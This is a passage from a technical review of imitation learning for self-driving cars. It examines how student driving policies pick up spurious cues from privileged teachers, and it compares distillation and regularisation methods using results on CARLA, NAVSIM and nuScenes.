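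The same behavior also led TransFuser and TCP to plan paths that left the road when the target point lay far beyond a right turn. TransFuser originally averaged its scene features into a single summary. Replacing that step with a transformer decoder, which can draw on separate parts of the scene, reduced the problem.

The target point is an unusual spurious cue. The teacher follows the dense route, so the target point does not cause its steering, but the point lies on that route and usually indicates the right direction. Unlike the previous action, it remains informative when the student takes over. It misleads the student where the straight line to the point differs from the route, as in a bend or behind a parked lorry.

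Nguyen and colleagues found that the bias persisted in TransFuser v5, which already had the better decoder. Two kinds of failure stood out, even in clear weather and light traffic. When the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the student failed to plan a coherent path. When it was in the next lane, the student steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic there.

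They blame how little route information the student gets and how late it enters the network. In TransFuser v5, a large decoder first plans from the scene, and then a much smaller network adjusts the path using the target point. This late adjustment gives the target point a strong influence on steering. The student chooses its speed separately, without the target point, so once the car has left the route, it may turn sharply at a speed that doesn't suit the turn.

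Their new student, TransFuser v6, drops the small network and feeds the target point into the decoder together with the scene. It also receives three target points instead of one (the last one passed, the current one and the next). A point usually counts as reached when the car is within 7.5 metres of it. With that setting, the next point was nearly always too far ahead to be useful, so Nguyen and colleagues reduced the distance to 3 metres in training and 5 metres in tests.

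| Student of LEAD | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5 | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| Target point enters with the scene | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

The last step on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the spread between training runs, but on Bench2Drive it is clear.

Weakening the shortcut had a cost, because heading for the target point had also brought the car back after a mistake. The draft gives these rates for Longest6 v2:

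| Events per kilometre | TransFuser v5 | TransFuser v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Car blocked | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Car strayed from the route | 0.10 | 0.33 |

CARLA ends a drive when the car is blocked for too long or strays more than 30 metres from its route. Together these two events happened 0.34 times per kilometre with either student, which explains why Route Completion stayed at about 63%. The new student was almost never blocked, but it strayed from its route three times as often as the other student.

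An evaluation that counted only route deviations would have favoured the biased student. Engineers who remove a cue like this one need to give the student another way to get back to the route, for instance by training it on recordings that start off course.

### The full student and the unseen town

The best version of TransFuser v6 reached 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95 on Bench2Drive, but much of that gain has nothing to do with the teacher's privilege. In the supplement's step-by-step account, the Longest6 v2 score rises by about 40 points in all:

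| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| New teacher | 11.5 |
| Route information | 8.1 |
| Radar | 0.5 |
| Larger and more varied data set | 7.4 |
| Retuned controller | 7.7 |
| Larger image network | 5.2 |

Retuning the controller, which turns the planned path into steering, contributed almost as much as the work on target points. The order of the changes may affect these figures, since each change builds on the ones before it.

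The larger data set also includes scenes meant to prevent another shortcut. In CARLA's usual recordings, the car is mostly behind other cars when it stops at a red light, so a student can learn to stop for the queue and ignore the light. Nguyen and colleagues made the red phases longer and removed the cars in front. They also recorded junctions where every light is green and traffic keeps crossing, so the teacher has to wait for a gap even though its light is green. They don't report a separate score for these scenes.

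Giving the student better sensors can narrow the visibility mismatch. TransFuser v6 scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone and 54 with LiDAR and radar added. A wider camera view did not clearly help, since replacing the all-round cameras with a 140-degree front view gave 57, a difference within the spread of the runs.

TransFuser v6 still falls far short of PDM-Lite in Town13, which is left out of its training data. Its normalised score there is 4.04, compared with 2.12 for TransFuser v5 and 58.50 for PDM-Lite. When Nguyen and colleagues added recordings from Town13 to the training data, the score rose to 14.65, so unfamiliar streets explain part of the gap but not most of it. Perception can't explain all of it either, because PlanT 2.0, which is given exact object positions, scored only 13.4 without training in the town.

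Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between student and teacher largely to cloning itself. They suggest letting the student drive during training and learn from a teacher's labels or from rewards.

LEAD's changes took detailed tuning for one simulator and one hand-written teacher, and the paper leaves open whether the same principles hold for learned teachers, human drivers or real roads. Its tests on real recordings don't answer this, because they used LEAD's data only to train perception, not to teach driving.

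### Human drivers as teachers

Researchers cannot change what a human driver noticed, so Grislain and colleagues widened the gap between teacher and student by limiting what the student sees. Their benchmark, IGDrivSim, uses Waymo's recordings of real traffic in a simulator called Waymax. Each scene lasts about nine seconds. The student controls the car that made the recording, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

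They trained students on about 153,000 scenes, first with cloning alone and then with cloning plus a penalty. For the penalty, the student drives the scene itself and loses one point for each time step in which it overlaps another vehicle and one for each time step off the road. The table shows the share of roughly 44,000 test scenes with at least one such event, averaged over three training runs.

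| What the student perceives | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalty | Off road, cloning | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24% | 21.17% | 7.78% | 6.69% |
| Own position, with errors of about 3 m | 22.26% | 20.94% | 8.73% | 7.25% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.00% | 21.70% | 7.96% | 6.85% |
| A circle of 6 m | 23.47% | 22.73% | 5.73% | 4.49% |
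| A circle of 4 m | 24.30% | 24.25% | 7.18% | 4.28% |
| A 120-degree cone of 4 m | 25.16% | 24.65% | 8.34% | 7.00% |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap makes cloning fail and that penalties reduce this effect. The driving results support this less clearly than the maze results did. A student that saw only 4 metres around it collided in 24% of scenes, and one that saw everything collided in 22%, so the student with the full view apparently made little use of anything more than 4 metres away. Cloned students with a 6-metre view left the road less often than those with the full view.

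The penalty also helped the student with the full view. Grislain and colleagues reply that this student has an imitation gap too, because the human driver may have heard a horn that the recording lacks. But the penalty also lets the student practise in situations it creates itself, which would help even without a gap. If closing the gap were the main benefit, the students with the narrowest views should improve most. The student limited to a 4-metre circle did improve most at staying on the road, but the three students with restricted views improved less at avoiding collisions than the one with the full view.

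The student with the cone-shaped view gives better evidence. It overlapped other vehicles in 3.70% of time steps with the penalty and 5.73% without it, while the penalty moved its path further from the human driver's. It drove more safely by departing from its teacher, which cloning never rewards. Grislain and colleagues also saw that students trained with the penalty braked hard when something entered their view, whereas human drivers had seen it earlier and braked gently.

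None of this identifies a spurious cue, since an imitation gap can exist with or without causal confusion.

### Teachers that learn to be copied

*LEAD* rewrites its teacher's rules by hand to make the teacher easier to copy, which is a manual version of an idea from robotics. If the teacher is learned, engineers can instead train it to be easy to copy. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), which trains the teacher and student together, calls a teacher "inimitable" if it uses privileged information in a way that lets the student learn only an average of its actions.

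In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train the teacher by reinforcement learning and reduce its reward whenever its action differs from the one a student would probably take. If the teacher can pass a hidden obstacle on either side, and exact data is needed to tell which side is quicker, this penalty favours a route that the student could also find.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, object that such a penalty changes the task, and that its weight needs careful adjustment for each environment. They restrict the teacher's information instead. In their notation, a student can copy its teacher perfectly if

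$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

which means that once we know the student's observation $o^S$, the teacher's observation $o^T$ tells us nothing more about the teacher's action $a^T$. PDM-Lite violates this condition every time it brakes for a hidden pedestrian.

RAIL trains two encoders, networks that compress an observation into a short list of numbers, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. Training makes their outputs similar when both observations come from the same moment and different when they don't. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help with this matching, so the encoders tend to discard it. A single driving policy then learns from the teacher's compressed observations, and the student's encoder replaces the teacher's for deployment.

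The policy's reward must not influence the encoders. If it did, training would push useful privileged information back into the teacher's encoding, and the student's encoder could not reproduce it.

In one of Mammadov and colleagues' test tasks, the student sees only the three squares in front of it, while the teacher sees every neighbouring square. An ordinary teacher moves sideways without turning because it can already see the squares beside it. A teacher restricted to the information it shares with the student has a reason to turn first, and the student can copy that. They report that RAIL substantially reduced the imitation gap in several simulated environments and outperformed strong alternatives, but none of the environments involved driving.

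Applying these methods to CARLA would require a different kind of teacher. Nguyen and colleagues consider joint training of teacher and student impractical in large driving simulations because it usually needs a trainable teacher and a great deal of simulated driving. PDM-Lite is a fixed set of rules, so a learned teacher such as Roach would be a more natural starting point.

Causal confusion can still arise in one way even if the student can imitate the teacher perfectly. RAIL's encoders learn from the teacher's drives, in which a car that has slowed down is often near a pedestrian. The student's encoder could learn to infer the pedestrian partly from the car's low speed, even though the pedestrian is in plain view and the teacher has no information that the student lacks.

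## Experiments that change what the teacher passes on

Low speed is a good predictor of whether the teacher is braking, but a poor predictor of lane positions or whether the light is green. A student that must reproduce the teacher's internal description of the scene, as well as its action, therefore gains less from relying on speed. Several groups have tested this by training similar students to copy different things from the teacher: its actions, probabilities, internal features or planning network.

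The drawback of passing on a privileged teacher's features is that they also describe things the student cannot see. A trace of the teacher's braking would still help the student guess those things.

### Roach's probabilities, features and value estimates

Zhang and colleagues trained camera-based students to copy Roach, their reinforcement-learning teacher. The students used Codevilla's network design, and each went through five rounds of DAgger, so they all learned partly from labels on their own driving.

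One student copied only Roach's steering and acceleration, and another copied its full probability distribution over actions. A third kind also had to reproduce 256 numbers from inside Roach's network, which a few small layers use to compute the action. For comparison, one student copied the actions of the Autopilot, a rule-based driver that comes with CARLA. The table gives results in busy NoCrash traffic in a new town with new weather.

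| What the student copied | Driving Score | Route Completion | Collisions with vehicles per km | Car blocked per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's actions | 43 | 62% | 0.63 | 19.4 |
| Roach's actions | 66 | 84% | 1.36 | 2.82 |
| Roach's probabilities | 79 | 91% | 0.53 | 3.39 |
| Roach's probabilities and features | 88 | 96% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| (Roach itself) | 96 | 100% | 0.04 | 0 |

Copying the teacher's action probabilities instead of its single actions cut collisions by more than half but did not stop the car from getting stuck. On the longer Leaderboard routes, it gave no clear advantage. When the student also copied the teacher's features, the car got stuck about a quarter as often.

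Some steps in the table change more than one thing. Students that output probabilities started training with Roach's action layers copied into them, so they received part of the planner as well as better labels. The student in the fourth row also received the navigation command at a different point in its network. The reported spread comes from repeated tests, so it is a poor guide to how much the results would vary between training runs.

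The command was moved earlier to give the student information it needed to match Roach's features. Roach's top-down drawing shows the route, so its features contain the route too. Codevilla's design uses the command only at the end, to choose between output branches, so the layer that had to match Roach's features had no information about where the car was supposed to turn. Feature matching did badly in that design. It helped once the command entered earlier, and it also helped on the Leaderboard routes, where the student received the direction of the next route point.

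Adding Roach's value estimate, its prediction of how well the drive will go, to the probabilities alone did not clearly help. Combining it with features made the student improve faster over the DAgger rounds.

Zhang and colleagues trace the figure of 19.4 in the last column to puddles, so the column is not a reliable measure of the inertia problem. Their version of CARLA sometimes drew reflections after rain as black patches, which the students treated as obstacles. The fault appeared only in the test weather. In dense traffic in the training town, the Autopilot's student fell from 88% success in familiar weather to 29% in new weather, while the student with Roach's features fell only from 86% to 82%. Roach's drawing contains no weather, so the features may have helped largely by making the student less sensitive to changes in appearance.

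### Keeping the teacher's planner

A student could reuse its teacher's planner instead of learning a new one. In *DriveAdapter* (2023), Jia, Gao and colleagues argue that the teacher Roach has no causal confusion because it learned from rewards, whereas a student acquires it by cloning. They therefore kept Roach's weights fixed and trained the rest of the system to supply Roach's input.

One experiment trained a perception network to predict Roach's top-down drawing from four cameras and a LiDAR, then fed the predictions to the frozen Roach. The system scored 8.9 on Town05 Long, compared with 74.2 for Roach with exact drawings. The predicted drawings had blurred lanes, missing vehicles and sometimes the wrong traffic light, and Roach had not been trained on such input.

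DriveAdapter corrects the errors inside Roach's network. After nearly every layer, a small trainable network called an adapter receives the layer's output $H_i$ along with features $F_i$ taken directly from the perception network. It produces a corrected version, which goes into the next frozen layer:

$$\tilde H_i = \mathrm{Adapter}_i(H_i, F_i), \qquad H_{i+1} = \mathrm{Roach}_{i+1}(\tilde H_i)$$

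The exact drawing is also available during training, so Jia and colleagues can compute $H_i^*$, the output layer $i$ should have produced. The alignment loss penalises the difference between $\tilde H_i$ and $H_i^*$.

Roach makes mistakes of its own, however. Adding a hand-written emergency-stop rule raised its score from 74.2 to 87.0. In frames where the rule overrules Roach, features that match Roach's would lead to the wrong action, so a mask $m$ switches the alignment loss off. A second loss compares the system's action $a$ with the action $a^*$ that the teacher and rule together chose. Leaving out the weights and the perception losses, the adapters minimise

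$$m \sum_i d(\tilde H_i, H_i^*) + \ell(a, a^*)$$

where $m$ is 0 in overruled frames and 1 otherwise, and $d$ is a smoothed absolute difference. The action error passes back through Roach's frozen layers and changes only the parts in front of them.

Jia and colleagues trained the following versions on 189,000 frames from other towns and tested them on Town05 Long.

| Version | Route Completion | Infraction Score | Driving Score |
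|---|---|---|---|
| Student copies actions only | 61.2 | 0.62 | 39.2 |
| Predicted drawing fed to frozen Roach | 93.2 | 0.09 | 8.9 |
| Predicted latent feature fed to frozen Roach | 100 | 0.39 | 39.0 |
| Full DriveAdapter | 92.3 | 0.69 | 61.7 |
| Roach's layers unfrozen | 73.2 | 0.72 | 49.0 |
| No alignment loss | 69.1 | 0.66 | 45.4 |
| No mask | 85.4 | 0.65 | 56.9 |
| No action loss | 90.5 | 0.52 | 47.1 |
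| Adapters on early layers only | 93.9 | 0.47 | 47.2 |
| Adapters on late layers only | 79.9 | 0.69 | 54.3 |

The latent feature in the third row is a compact list of numbers from deeper in Roach's network. Predicting it worked much better than predicting the drawing, probably because errors had fewer frozen layers in which to build up.

### Does this avoid causal confusion?

Jia, Gao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for DriveAdapter*, conclude from the Route Completion figures that the frozen teacher avoids causal confusion. But Route Completion is an indirect sign, because a car that seldom waits will seldom fail to start again. The system that worked from predicted drawings perceived its surroundings very poorly and committed many violations, yet it still completed 93% of its routes.

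Jia and colleagues also mention a simpler reason why the car keeps moving. The navigation system already supplies the route, so they draw it into Roach's input rather than predict it. The input therefore always shows a clear path ahead, and they say the model "naturally has the tendency to move". The action-only student doesn't pass a drawn route to a trained planner, so its lower completion could come from this difference.

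The drawn route can't explain everything, though, because the version with unfrozen layers and the version without the alignment loss also had it, and they completed only 73% and 69% of their routes. These two results are the best evidence for DriveAdapter. The version without the alignment loss had the same frozen planner as the full system, so freezing the planner was not enough to keep the car moving, and the adapters also had to learn to reproduce the planner's internal features.

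Higher route completion may simply reflect more reckless driving. The system with the predicted latent feature finished every route, but its Infraction Score was 0.39 against 0.62 for the action-only student, and their Driving Scores were nearly equal. Some of that difference arises because a car that drives further has more chances to break a rule. Under the older penalty rule, if the action-only student had kept breaking rules at the same rate to the end of the route, its Infraction Score would have been roughly $0.62^{1/0.612}$, or 0.46. The same rough correction gives 0.67 for the full DriveAdapter and 0.64 with unfrozen layers. So the latent-feature system seems to have driven somewhat less safely than the action-only student, while the full system completed more of the route without more violations per kilometre.

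Cloning does not always leave a car stuck, either. Jia and colleagues list ThinkTwice, a cloned student with a more elaborate planner of its own, at 95.5% Route Completion and a Driving Score of 65.0, slightly better than DriveAdapter on both. (An added path-prediction output took DriveAdapter to 65.9.)

It is unclear which cue causes the stalling. Jia and colleagues attribute it to the neighbouring cars. Because a traffic light is small in the image and cars are large, the student may learn to copy the cars around it, and then stall at the front of a queue, where the others are all waiting for it to move. Codevilla and colleagues had earlier attributed stalling to the car's own speed. Both explanations predict that the car will stay stopped at a green light, so the scores cannot distinguish them. Changing the speed reading while keeping the images the same would help, as would adding a moving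 car in the next lane, but the DriveAdapter experiments include neither test.

Freezing the planner does not remove the suspect input, because DriveAdapter still passes Roach the car's speed, steering, throttle and brake readings unchanged. Roach may use these readings well, since it lost reward during training when it stood still too long. But the adapters learn from recordings of Roach's driving, and the later ones work on features that already include the readings. When the cameras miss a pedestrian, such an adapter could infer one from the car's braking, as in the invented hazard example, and the frozen planner would not prevent this.

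The last two rows of the table fit this worry. Adapters on the early layers, which process the drawing before the model combines it with the car's own readings, gave 93.9% completion, compared with 79.9% for adapters on the late layers. Jia and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the late adapters lack detail about the scene and so end up cloning. The early-only version also drove far more recklessly, which by itself tends to raise completion.

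The full system still sometimes gets stuck for reasons unrelated to spurious cues. In one case, it stops well short of a pedestrian whom CARLA has programmed to cross only when the car comes closer, so neither moves. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that matching internal features reduces stalling, but it is far from showing that causal confusion is gone.

### Matching several layers

*Coaching a Teachable Student*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group), lets the student keep its own planner but makes more of its network resemble the teacher's. The teacher works on a top-down drawing and the student on three camera images, so their early features have different layouts. An alignment module uses the cameras' geometry to find which part of each image corresponds to each patch of road, and rearranges the image features into a top-down grid. Each of the student's next three blocks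 of layers can then copy the corresponding block in the teacher.

This rearrangement was essential. Without it, feature matching raised the Driving Score only from 39.48 to 40.64 on Longest6, an older version of the Longest6 v2 routes. With it, the results were as follows.

| Version | Driving Score | Route Completion | Infraction Score | Vehicle collisions | Car blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
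| Copies the planned path | 44.10 | 65.84 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Also matches features | 49.69 | 81.10 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Teacher also gets safety hints | 55.55 | 81.97 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Coaching added | 58.36 | 78.79 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| (Rule-based driver) | 71.96 | 77.46 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Only the step from the first row to the second isolates feature distillation, which adds 5.6 points. The paper also reports 44.10 without distillation and 55.55 with it, but this gain, about twice as large, includes the effect of a better teacher. That teacher's drawing has two added "safety hints". One shows where other road users are likely to go, and the other highlights those the car might hit if it kept its present controls.

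Again, feature matching raised Route Completion a lot but made driving less safe, tripling the rate of collisions with vehicles. The choice of matching loss involved a similar trade-off. One version that matched three layers reached an Infraction Score of 0.87 with 63% completion, while the final loss gave 0.68 with 82%. Their Driving Scores were only 3.6 points apart. The apparent cure for stalling may partly be a shift towards bolder driving.

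This student has no speed input and no earlier frames, so dependence on the speedometer cannot explain why it got stuck, and feature matching cannot have helped by weakening that dependence. The student may still have used neighbouring cars as a cue. Ordinary congestion is another possible explanation, because the rule-based driver that originally supplied the demonstrations has exact data and still got stuck about as often as the finished student. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of their teacher's remaining failures to time-outs at crowded junctions.

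Coaching, the last addition, makes difficult targets easier early in training. For the half of the examples where the student's error is largest, the target becomes

$$\lambda \cdot \text{student's output} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{teacher's output}$$

and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as training continues. The student can thus put off copying what it finds hardest. But by the end it faces the teacher's unaltered targets, including any that depend on hidden information, so coaching does not close the imitation gap.

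*iPad* (2025) lists Bench2Drive results for the older student TCP with and without its teacher's features. The features raised the Driving Score from 49.30 to 59.90 and the share of successful routes from 20% to 30%. Success in situations governed by traffic signs rose from 29% to 46%. These gains suggest that the student learned more about what should determine its actions, though better perception of signs would have the same effect.

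Such scores are now low. *MAPLE* (2026) reports Bench2Drive scores of 64.2 for DriveAdapter and 85.1 for SimLingo, and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 94.70 for TransFuser v6. But the teachers differ too. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that many of the older students copied a weaker teacher, Think2Drive, while several newer ones copy PDM-Lite. The scores therefore don't show that feature distillation is worse than the methods that replaced it. PDM-Lite and LEAD are hand-written programs with no learned features, so researchers who switched to them got better demonstrations but could no longer distill the teacher's features.

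Passing on less can also help. The paper on speed scoring changes the planning objective so that the student scores possible speeds instead of imitating the teacher's speed. With demonstrations from Think2Drive, this raised UniAD's Driving Score by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7, bringing both to about 75. It lowered TransFuser v6's score by 2.4 points. The paper links the difference to how ambiguous each teacher's speed is, and LEAD's designers had already removed many speed labels that a student's inputs could not explain.

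### Learned teachers on recorded human driving

*DistillDrive* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce "status leakage", its term for planners relying too heavily on a spurious cue, the car's own speed and motion. The teacher receives the annotated positions of road users and lanes, and learns from recorded human driving with an added reward term. The student uses cameras and has the same kind of decoder as the teacher. It copies the teacher's features at two depths and the probabilities the teacher gives to several possible paths. Both models also have to predict the car's speed and motion from their internal features, which is one way the method keeps them from relying on a direct reading.

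The open-loop results on nuScenes favour features over outputs:

| What the student copied | Collisions | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the teacher | 0.132% | 0.640 m |
| Path probabilities | 0.129% | 0.586 m |
| Early (encoder) features | 0.084% | 0.588 m |
| Late (decoder) features | 0.092% | 0.585 m |
| The teacher's predicted path | 0.183% | 0.590 m |

The last row comes from the supplement to *DistillDrive* (2025). The student predicted the human's path better, but its plans led to more collisions, which is the pattern that would worry de Haan. However, on the 4,819 test cases that Zhai and colleagues counted, the difference between collision rates of 0.132% and 0.183% is two or three cases, and the benefit of copying features is about two cases. When the student already had the paper's other two components, adding distillation lowered the collision rate from 0.075% to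 0.067%, which is less than one case.

The results on NAVSIM are firmer. Distillation raised a TransFuser student's score there from 83.5 to 85.8 out of 100. Yu and colleagues designed the reinforcement-learning component to reduce status leakage, but adding it last lowered the score slightly, from 86.0 to 85.5. They attribute the drop to TransFuser receiving the car's speed and motion as a direct input, which conflicts with their method of learning these from features. They did not test the student with the speed reading set to zero or changed, as Li and Tang did with other planners, so the results don't show whether the student relies on that reading less.

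By late 2026, students taught in quite different ways had reached about 95 on NAVSIM. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a privileged teacher by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds built from recorded traffic, then passes on only the paths that it drives. Its camera-based student scored 94.8, equal to the human drivers in the recordings, and 95.3 with extra simulated scenes. The teacher scored 95.8. Copying a driving teacher's features is evidently not necessary for a high score, at least on this benchmark. (The student's vision network did copy features, but from general image models that know nothing about driving.)

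DriveZero's teacher can also produce a different path for the same scene when given a different goal, which a recording can't do. The student receives a matching navigation command. The same images and speed reading then go with several correct paths, so the car's past motion becomes a poorer guide to where it should steer. This should weaken one of the shortcuts that nuScenes encouraged. It would help less with braking, because braking often stays the same whichever way the car is going and the student still receives the car's speed and motion.

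*FPD-Drive* (2026) extends the teacher's privileged information to include the future. According to the paper, students of this teacher do better than students trained by self-distillation without the future. The best version learned from up to six of the teacher's paths per scene and scored 94.9, compared with 94.6 when learning from one. A teacher with this information could easily provide the kind of early-braking label that misled PlanT 2.0. NAVSIM would probably not expose the problem, because a needless stop there doesn't change the situations the planner faces next.

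### Faults that the student takes over from its teacher

In the cases so far, the teacher acted for good reasons that the student missed, but the teacher may itself rely on the wrong cues. The Roach paper acknowledges that Roach brakes on multi-lane roads for cars in neighbouring lanes. Roach's reward depended on a simple obstacle detector that counted those cars as obstacles. The cars really do cause Roach's braking, so a student that copies this behaviour has identified the cause correctly and still drives badly. A test that only measures whether the student uses the same causes as the teacher would miss this problem.

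Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee a teacher free of bad cues. A teacher that learns by cloning, as in *Coaching a Teachable Student*, is even less certain to be free of them, because it can become causally confused itself, as de Haan's students did even with no gap in information between student and teacher.

There is some evidence that students inherit their teacher's habits. Jia and colleagues describe a case in which DriveAdapter stops too far behind the line at a junction. When the light turns green, it sets off to turn left at the same moment as a nearby vehicle, and they collide. Roach has the same habit and the same kind of collision. This is the clearest case of inheritance in these driving experiments, but also the least surprising, since DriveAdapter contains Roach's planner. It shows a shared stopping habit but does not identify an input that Roach wrongly relies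 on.

When Jia and colleagues removed the mask, the adapters had to match Roach's features even where the emergency rule had overruled Roach, and the Driving Score fell from 61.7 to 56.9. This suggests that copying the teacher's mistakes made the driving worse. But these were mistakes of every kind, and the drop may partly reflect two losses pulling the adapters in opposite directions.

None of these driving studies directly tests whether a student inherits its teacher's spurious cues. A test would need two teachers that drive about equally well on the recordings, one of which relies on a known bad cue. Researchers would train identical students on each teacher, then change the cue and see which students react. Roach would be a convenient subject. Researchers could remove the cars in neighbouring lanes from its drawing and from the student's camera images, then check whether teacher and student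 both stop braking.

Controlled studies in other fields give mixed results. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), which is about internet traffic, planted a visible shortcut and tested whether a distilled student relied on it more. It did not, and the measured difference was slightly in the opposite direction. A teacher that relied on the shortcut did make its student over-confident, but the effect was small. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose by 0.0086.

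In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), small networks learn from large ones to classify sprays of particles from collisions. The students inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. However, on examples where a student trained without the teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's errors.

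A student may also learn shortcuts from its training data even when its teacher is good. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added artificial spurious correlations to the images used to teach students part of a larger model's task. With simple distillation methods, the students' accuracy on test images fell almost to chance. Students performed well with SubDistill, a method that trains them to follow more closely how the teacher reaches its answer. This agrees with the driving experiments in which matching features helped more than matching actions.

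It is hard to say how far this applies to driving, because a classifier's errors, unlike a driving model's, do not affect its later inputs.

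## Trials of training methods meant to discourage spurious cues

Engineers who have only a teacher's recordings cannot change the teacher, but when training the student they can hide an input, add a penalty to the training error or replace part of the teacher's path. These methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the spurious cue.

### Hiding a cue that engineers already know

Engineers who suspect that a model relies on the car's past motion can use dropout, which removes inputs at random during training. ChauffeurNet's designers did this with the trail of past positions. De Haan and colleagues tried dropout on the tasks in which they had given the student the teacher's previous action. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their own method did. Of three Atari games, it improved the score only in UpNDown.

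Dropout can fail because a network can detect that an input is missing and learn a separate rule for that case. In the invented hazard example, a flexible student would learn to brake based on its sensors in training frames that lack the previous action. In the other frames, it would still learn to "brake if a hazard is seen or I was braking". If the previous action is available on the road, the student follows this second rule and keeps braking once it has started. Dropout can help only because the two rules share parts of the network, so learning one affects the other.

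The cue is harder to remove when the student takes video as input. The student needs past frames to estimate how fast other cars are moving, but those frames also show how its own car moved, and therefore what the driver did.

Wen and colleagues, who named the copycat problem in 2020, measured it on six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. In every task, the cloned students' actions were easier to predict than the teacher's. In the Humanoid task, the network's squared error was nearly forty times smaller for the students than for the teacher. Students that were more predictable relative to their teacher tended to earn less reward. Some students controlling a running robot called HalfCheetah never moved from their starting position, much like a car that stays at a green light.

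Their remedy adds an opponent to the training. An encoder $E$ compresses the recent observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns these into an action. The opponent $D$ tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the features, while the encoder learns to prevent this. Removing every trace of the previous action would do damage, because the correct action is usually the same as the last one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the opponent the correct current action $a_t$. Whatever the two actions have in common is then no secret, and the encoder gains nothing by removing it. In simplified form, training solves

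$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \ell\big(F(e_t),\,a_t\big) + \lambda K - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t, a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error, $K$ penalises the total amount of information in the features, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are weights.

This would partly work in the hazard example. Once we know whether a hazard is present now, the current sensor report adds no information about the teacher's previous action. The encoder can therefore keep the report, but it is penalized for keeping the previous action. If the penalty is strong enough, the student brakes based only on its sensors and is wrong in 3% of frames.

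However, the best rule for these sensors also uses the report from one frame ago, which lowers the error to 1.8%. A sighting one frame ago reveals that the teacher was braking then, so the opponent penalises this useful memory too. The method cannot distinguish a trace of the teacher's action from a memory of its cause when both carry the same information.

The method improved results on the robot tasks, where the inputs are short lists of numbers. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) object in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that the method does not scale to camera images. They replace the opponent with a different training target.

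Chuang and colleagues use a network with two streams. The first receives the recent frames and learns to predict only the change in the teacher's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. The second receives the current frame and the first stream's internal features, and predicts the action itself. A driver's action seldom changes from one frame to the next, so predicting a change requires attention to whatever prompted it. Chuang and colleagues also stop the second stream's error from altering the first stream. Otherwise, training could push information about the previous action back into the first stream's features, because it would reduce the second stream's error.

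The justification starts from the goal of making the memory features $m_t$ as informative as possible about the current action, given that the previous one is known. That quantity is hard to compute, but with $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ it satisfies

$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\geq\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

where $I$ is shared information and $H$ is uncertainty. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training can concentrate on reducing the second, which means predicting the change well.

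Replacing the original goal with this lower bound weakens the argument, though, because the lower bound rewards storing the previous action wherever it helps to predict a change, which the original goal never does. In the hazard example, the previous action helps to predict when the brake is released, because only a car that was braking can release its brake. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective cannot guarantee complete removal of information about the previous action, but conclude from their tests that it removes enough to prevent most copycat behaviour in image-based tasks.

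They tested the method in CARLA with a scripted privileged teacher and report better driving than with earlier methods. They withheld the car's speed from every student so that a single frame would not be enough to drive from. The trial therefore covers cues in past frames but not the speed reading that Codevilla and colleagues blamed for the inertia problem.

### Starting from a simpler model's answer

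A student that receives only the latest frame is a limited driver, but its errors do not come from copying the previous action, because it cannot infer that action by comparing two frames. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) use such a model to guide a larger one. Their method, called priming, computes a rough answer from the inputs that engineers consider most relevant, such as the most recent frame, and passes it to the full network as an extra input.

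The full network can start from the rough answer and use the older frames to refine it. Wen and colleagues argue that this shortcut is better than copying and easier to find, so the network is less likely to learn to copy. They report clear gains over several feature selection and data augmentation methods in CARLA, simulated robot control and image classification.

Priming changes which solution training finds first, but it doesn't change which one fits the recordings best. In the hazard example, the rough answer would be "brake if the sensors report a hazard", with an error of 3%. A network that kept training could still lower the error to 1.3% by also using the previous action. Priming also needs a key input that doesn't contain the cue, so it would not help with the dashboard brake light, which is visible in the latest frame.

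### Spreading attention over objects

Engineers may not know which part of a camera image is the spurious cue. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random so that the student cannot depend on any one of them.

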